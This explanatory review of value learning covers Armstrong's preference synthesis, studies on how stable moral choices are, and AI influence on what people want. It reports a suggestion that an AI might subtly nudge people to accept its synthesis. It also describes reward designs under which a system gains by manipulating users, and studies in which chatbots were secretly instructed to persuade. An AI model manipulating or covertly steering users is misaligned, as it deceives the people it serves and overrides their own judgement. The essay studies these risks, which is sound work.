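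In *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, Charlie Steiner distrusts this part of the procedure most, because people often state principles about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine followed them. Steiner thinks Armstrong's system needs meta-preferences only because it collects many separate judgements and has no full model of the person to make them consistent. A commenter on the post suggested having a system find cases where its possible generalisations disagree and ask people about them. Steiner replied that people's answers also become unreliable in unfamiliar cases, which are the cases where the system would rely on them most.

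Steiner's preference for large models over hand-designed parts draws on the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation about the history of AI research. When Lucas Perry raised the same point in an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong answered that researchers can check whether an image classifier is right, but they have no correct utility function to compare a synthesis with. Researchers therefore can't use more data to determine, for example, how much to simplify someone's values. The lack of a correct answer to check against is a fair reason not to rely on data alone, but it also means that nobody can measure whether Armstrong's own defaults are good.

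### Judging the result

Armstrong aims to construct a utility function rather than discover one, so there is no true version to check the result against. He told AXRP that this is no reason for despair. Value learning doesn't have to fail, because there is no single correct function it must find, but success isn't guaranteed.

He would judge a synthesis by how well it respects the preferences it started from, after correcting factual errors. If someone wants to date a man only because she wrongly thinks he would make her happy, the system should keep her preference for being happy and drop her preference for dating him. The system wouldn't correct moral faults in the same way, so the synthesis of a cruel person's preferences would be cruel unless the person had strong meta-preferences against cruelty.

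He also rejects reflective equilibrium as the goal because he wants to stay close to the starting point. In reflective equilibrium, someone has revised their preferences until they all agree with each other. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate and becomes a little more so at every step, with each version approving of the next. Eventually he values insects as much as people, then rocks as much as people, and finally removes humanity to protect the mountains, which would horrify the first version.

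Some preferences refer to the synthesis itself. "I want a simple moral system" is a simple preference, so a procedure that favoured simplicity could give it extra weight and then favour simplicity even more. Armstrong prevents most of these loops by putting meta-preferences in an order and letting each one affect only those below it. The ordering doesn't handle preferences that refer to themselves, such as "give less weight to all simple meta-preferences", and he lists these as an unsolved problem.

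He worries most about a far more common case, in which people reject an AI system's account of their preferences simply because it came from a machine. He expects nearly everyone would do this. He considers this meta-preference reasonable, but no synthesis can satisfy a wish not to have one's values synthesised. One option is to involve people in building the utility function so that they feel it is theirs. He also suggested that, if the result were safe enough, designers might want the AI to nudge people subtly towards accepting it. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the result instead, since anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less and have more reason to rebel.

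## Are the components stable enough to guide an AI system?

Even a good synthesis describes a person as they were when they answered the questions. An AI system that acts on it a month later relies on four assumptions:

1. The person gives the same answer when someone repeats a question.
2. They give the same answer when someone words the question differently.
3. The weights behind their answers stay the same over time.
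4. The AI system doesn't itself change what they want.

Each kind of stability can fail while the others hold. Someone who finds two flats almost equally good may pick a different one every day, even though the weights she puts on rent and light never change. Someone else may give the same answer every time he is asked because a chatbot has talked him into a firm opinion.

### Asking the same question again

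In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and six of these pairs appeared in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to notice.

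In the first of two studies, the patients differed in four features, such as how many decades of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. The second study used five features, including time on the waiting list, and showed the repeated pairs twice per session. The researchers analysed only people who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 of the 30 recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second.

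Response stability is how often a person gives their usual answer to a repeated question. If someone picks patient A eight times out of ten, her response stability for that pair is 80%. Average stability was at least 99% on easy pairs, where nearly everyone agreed. On the four pairs that divided participants, it was between 86% and 90%, so people departed from their usual answer 10–14% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were completely consistent.

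The best predictor of wavering was how close the choice was. People were more likely to waver when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the wavering. The second study asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds on one divisive pair, compared with 9.1 for their usual ones. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain the wavering either, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five features.

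The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. Someone who picks patient A 86% of the time behaves as if A scores about 1.8 higher than B, and someone who picks A 99% of the time behaves as if the gap is about 4.6. How often a person randomly wavers therefore indicates how strongly they feel, but their choices are least stable in the close cases, which reveal the most about their trade-offs.

A person who wavers may also be indifferent between two patients, in which case choosing A one day and B the next is consistent. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, the patients aren't indifferent to the outcome, so a system that helps to allocate kidneys should recognise when its user has no real preference.

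Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with up to five sessions and eight features per patient. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session again had 60 pairs, including six that appeared twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were least consistent when some features favoured one patient and some the other.

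### Asking in different words

Answers to one question can be quite stable and still conflict with answers to another. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of bets like these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

In one experiment, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in several pairs, and later set the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. In those pairs, a system that learned from the students' choices would give them the safe bet, while one that learned from their prices would give them the long shot. Collecting more choices or more prices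 wouldn't show which system was right.

A common explanation for why people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another is that they start from the prize when setting a price, but pay more attention to the chance of winning when choosing. This supports the view that people often construct their preferences when asked about them.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues found in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the wording of a question also affects the feedback that AI systems learn from. In their game, a van loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught participants these scores, so everyone had the same reward function, and then asked them to compare short paths.

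| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Away from the destination | Towards the destination |
| Coins collected | 2 | 0 |
| Points so far | −1 | −3 |
| Best possible final score | 36 | 40 |

Suppose path A has more points so far, but path B reflects better driving. Most methods assume that people compare the points. If people judge the driving instead, a system that makes this assumption will misread their answers.

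The researchers gave each of three wordings of a question to nine people. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", rather than "Which path do you prefer?", slightly but significantly improved how well people's answers fit the points earned so far. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random jumps, a question designed to make answers fit one model made them fit a different model significantly better. Wording can therefore change people's answers, but its effects are hard to predict.

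Displaying the relevant scores beside each path and training people to calculate them both had stronger effects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest using such training to bring people's answers closer to the model that a learning method assumes. They intend it to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Their participants had few preferences of their own to change, because the researchers supplied the scores, so it's unclear whether similar training would alter the tastes of someone judging real chatbot answers. The study does show that training can produce consistent answers, so consistency doesn't prove that a preference is stable.

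### Is there anything stable to find?

A more radical argument is that human values don't exist as stable objects. On this view, "values" are useful descriptions of behaviour, and several descriptions may fit equally well, just as a mountain with three summits could count as one mountain or three. Circumstances can also affect behaviour more than values do. In a 1973 experiment, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man who seemed to need help. About 63% of those with time to spare helped him, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. An observer who saw only one group would get a misleading idea of how much such students value helping strangers.

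The same argument challenges Armstrong's proposal to look for preferences in mental models. A man choosing between tea and coffee may have no model of the choice until someone asks. He might then imagine a large coffee and a small tea, and a different question might lead him to imagine different sizes. If so, mental models are no more stable than the values they were supposed to explain. Armstrong answers that the man still has lasting tastes, a general liking for pleasant things, and views about how to make such choices, and that these can settle the matter.

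The radical argument seems right about close choices but too strong in general. Almost everyone, on almost any day, would rather not be injured or lose someone they love. The near-perfect consistency on easy kidney pairs also suggests that some comparisons are very stable, whether or not values are objects.

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, give a more precise account of what might stay the same. They propose that people prefer one option to another because of the properties they have in mind, which the theory calls salient. If M is the set of salient properties, then

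$$x \succsim_M y \iff \{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\} \geq \{P \in M : y \text{ has } P\}$$

The left side means that the person likes x at least as much as y. The right side compares the salient properties of x with those of y, using the weighing relation, a fixed ranking of combinations of properties. Preferences change when M changes, even though the weighing relation stays the same.

In their example, a person chooses between cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. Her weighing relation ranks both properties together first, then health alone, then sweetness alone, then neither. The table shows how she would choose between a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that isn't sweet.

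| What she has in mind | Which cake she prefers |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | The healthy one |
| Only sweetness | The sweet one |
| Only health | The healthy one |
| Neither | No preference |

Someone who saw her choose the healthy cake on Monday and the sweet one on Tuesday might conclude that her values had changed, although only her attention had changed. Preference reversals may work similarly, if setting a price draws attention to the prize.

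Dietrich and List prove that two conditions are enough for a single weighing relation to explain all of someone's changing preferences, given a technical assumption about which sets of properties can be salient. She must be indifferent between options with the same salient properties, and a newly salient property must not change her preference between two options that both lack it.

One objection is that the theory could explain any change in preference after the fact by claiming that the person's attention had moved. Dietrich and List respond that the theory makes testable predictions once researchers commit to a further assumption. For example, if a person can have at most three properties in mind, she can sort options into at most eight levels of preference, because three properties have only eight combinations.

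An AI system given a person's weighing relation would still have to select the properties to apply it to. It could use the properties the person has in mind today, all those that ever matter to them, or those they ought to consider. Dietrich and List's framework can represent an ideal set of properties, but choosing that set requires a normative assumption.

### Noise or a change of mind?

Suppose two people each choose patient A in eight of ten sessions. The first person chooses patient B in the third and seventh sessions, while the second switches to patient B for the last two. Both have a response stability of 80%, but the second person seems more likely to have changed their mind.

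Keswani and colleagues looked for such changes by fitting a separate set of weights to each person's answers in each session and comparing what the different sets predicted. The predictions should agree less as the gap between sessions grows if a person's weights are drifting, but not if the weights are fixed and the answers are merely noisy. Agreement did fall with longer gaps, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.12.

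Boerstler and colleagues had made a similar comparison in their second study. Models trained on separate sessions from the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people and 89% for models of a simulated person who followed fixed rules. The researchers took the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide.

But the simulated person always answered consistently, so ordinary noise could explain at least some of the gap. The small difference between 80% and 73% may be misleading too. Each whole-person model learned from all of that person's sessions, while each session model learned from only 60 answers, which would lower its agreement with other models. These figures probably understate how much people resemble their earlier selves.

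Keswani and colleagues also divided their participants into four groups, according to whether their answers and weights were more or less stable than the median.

| Answers | Fitted weights | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more on the features that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They also simplified, but started with more complex weights |
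| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used the most features and kept changing their weights |

Noise seems to best explain the people with stable weights but unstable answers. Those with unstable weights and answers are harder to interpret. Keswani and colleagues report that the total change in these people's weights rose strongly over the sessions, but this measure adds up the changes between sessions, so it can never fall. Noisy answers would also make the fitted weights vary even if the real ones were fixed.

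Prediction errors provide better evidence. Models that were each trained on one person's answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for people with unstable weights and answers than for people with stable ones. The difference was only 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 did worse than the individual models in every group. The individual models for people with unstable weights and answers also usually became less accurate as those people answered more questions after training. Pure noise would produce errors at a steady rate, so the way these people made decisions probably changed.

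Even a real change can have different explanations. Someone who considers eight features at first and only three by the end may have worked out what matters to her, or she may be tired of reading about kidney patients. A system should learn from her later answers in the first case and from her earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

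The study also covered only about eight days on average, even for people who completed all five sessions. It can't show how much people's moral views change over years, or how consistent doctors would be when choosing between real patients.

### When the system changes the person

A system that learns what people want can also influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function depend on their state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

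In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows him some, he becomes a believer and wants more. Showing him one is worth −100 by his original preferences and 100 by a believer's. The system must use some version of Bob's preferences to score its actions, and two simple options are

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

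The real-time version judges each action by Bob's state of mind at that moment, $\theta_t$. The initial version always uses the state of mind he started with, $\theta_0$. Suppose the system has ten chances to show him a conspiracy theory, and doing nothing scores zero. If it shows him one every time, its real-time score is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so it gains by converting him. Under the initial version, the same behaviour scores −1,000, so it should leave him alone.

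| What the system maximises | Bob starts as a non-believer | Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Show conspiracy theories | Show conspiracy theories |
| Initial reward | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |

Using Bob's initial preferences protects him only if those preferences were worth keeping. If he already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him even if he would otherwise have lost interest.

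Both problems could arise with familiar designs. A recommendation system designed to maximise clicks over time roughly maximises real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A developer who trains a reward model once and then optimises a chatbot against it may be using initial reward. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a man called Charlie while he still approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot may keep encouraging these patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them.

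The mathematics doesn't determine whether an influence is bad. The numbers for the conspiracy theories could be exactly the same as for piano lessons that a child dislikes at first and later loves, but many parents would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences change. Each one either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many situations the system could only do nothing.

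These simplified examples show what a system would gain by changing people, but not how much real systems can change them. In conversation, at least, current systems are very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and champion debaters in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, and nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

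Hidden persuasion seems to be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by a statistically significant but small 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, some people who had used the ordinary chatbot had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their attitudes about ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations.

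This is reassuring about chatbots that drop occasional hints, but less so for value learning, because a system that asks people what they want has to discuss the subject openly. The hidden persuasion also came from a written instruction, whereas a system trained to maximise later satisfaction might learn more effective methods. Because the open conversation came at the end of the study, the comparison doesn't show how long its larger effect would last.

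*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that such conversations could strengthen it. A system that discusses people's views with them might therefore make their later answers less stable. However, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence so far that AI persuasion has these effects outside studies.

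### What could a system do?

One response is to use the person's preferences from a chosen moment. *Static vs dynamic alignment* contrasts systems that follow what people wanted during training with systems that follow what they want now, and considers the second kind better but less likely to result from training. But following someone's current wishes isn't always better. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Obeying her would remove the protection she asked for, but refusing would take away her right to change her mind.

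Averaging a person's answers works well against noise. If she gives her usual answer 86% of the time and her mistakes are independent, the majority of three answers will match her usual one about 95% of the time, and the majority of five about 98%. Averaging works badly when she has changed her mind, since the person who chose patient A eight times and then B twice would still get A. Giving more weight to recent answers could help, but it would also make the system more sensitive to passing moods. Averaging Alice's two wishes might mean fast food every other day, which she never asked for.

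Averaging over the goals that a system might have in future creates another problem. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* considers an AI that maximises whichever utility function it ends up with, so it has no reason to resist correction. Without further safeguards, the AI would gain by manipulating people into giving it a function that is easy to score highly on. The paper proposes penalising both switches to a higher-scoring function and actions that take more effort.

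Asking again could show whether an answer still holds, but it takes people's time, and the questions can change the answers. *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* describes a person and an AI making dinner together. While asking what the person would like, the AI might mention that one dish is healthier or more popular, and so change what they want. Armstrong's limit of one short question per period would reduce this influence but also prevent most of the repetition needed to average out noise.

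A system could also remain uncertain, acting on the easy comparisons, where people are very consistent, and leaving the close ones to the person. That would suit someone choosing a flat with time to think. But it gives up much of the benefit of automation, because close cases are often the ones where people want help. A hospital also can't leave the choice open indefinitely, because somebody has to receive the kidney.

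Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons. If a participant says she now ignores obesity because she thinks counting it is unfair, the system has better grounds for following her later answers than if she says she was tired. But people sometimes invent reasons after making a judgement, and asking for reasons may prompt them to do so.

Reasons might also help separate acceptable influence from manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as using deception to avoid that process. By this standard, Bob's new beliefs would count for less if the system had lied to him. The standard is harder to apply when everything the system says is true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came largely from presenting more information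 more quickly. A person who changes their mind after such a conversation could give good reasons for doing so, even though the system had selected which reasons they heard.
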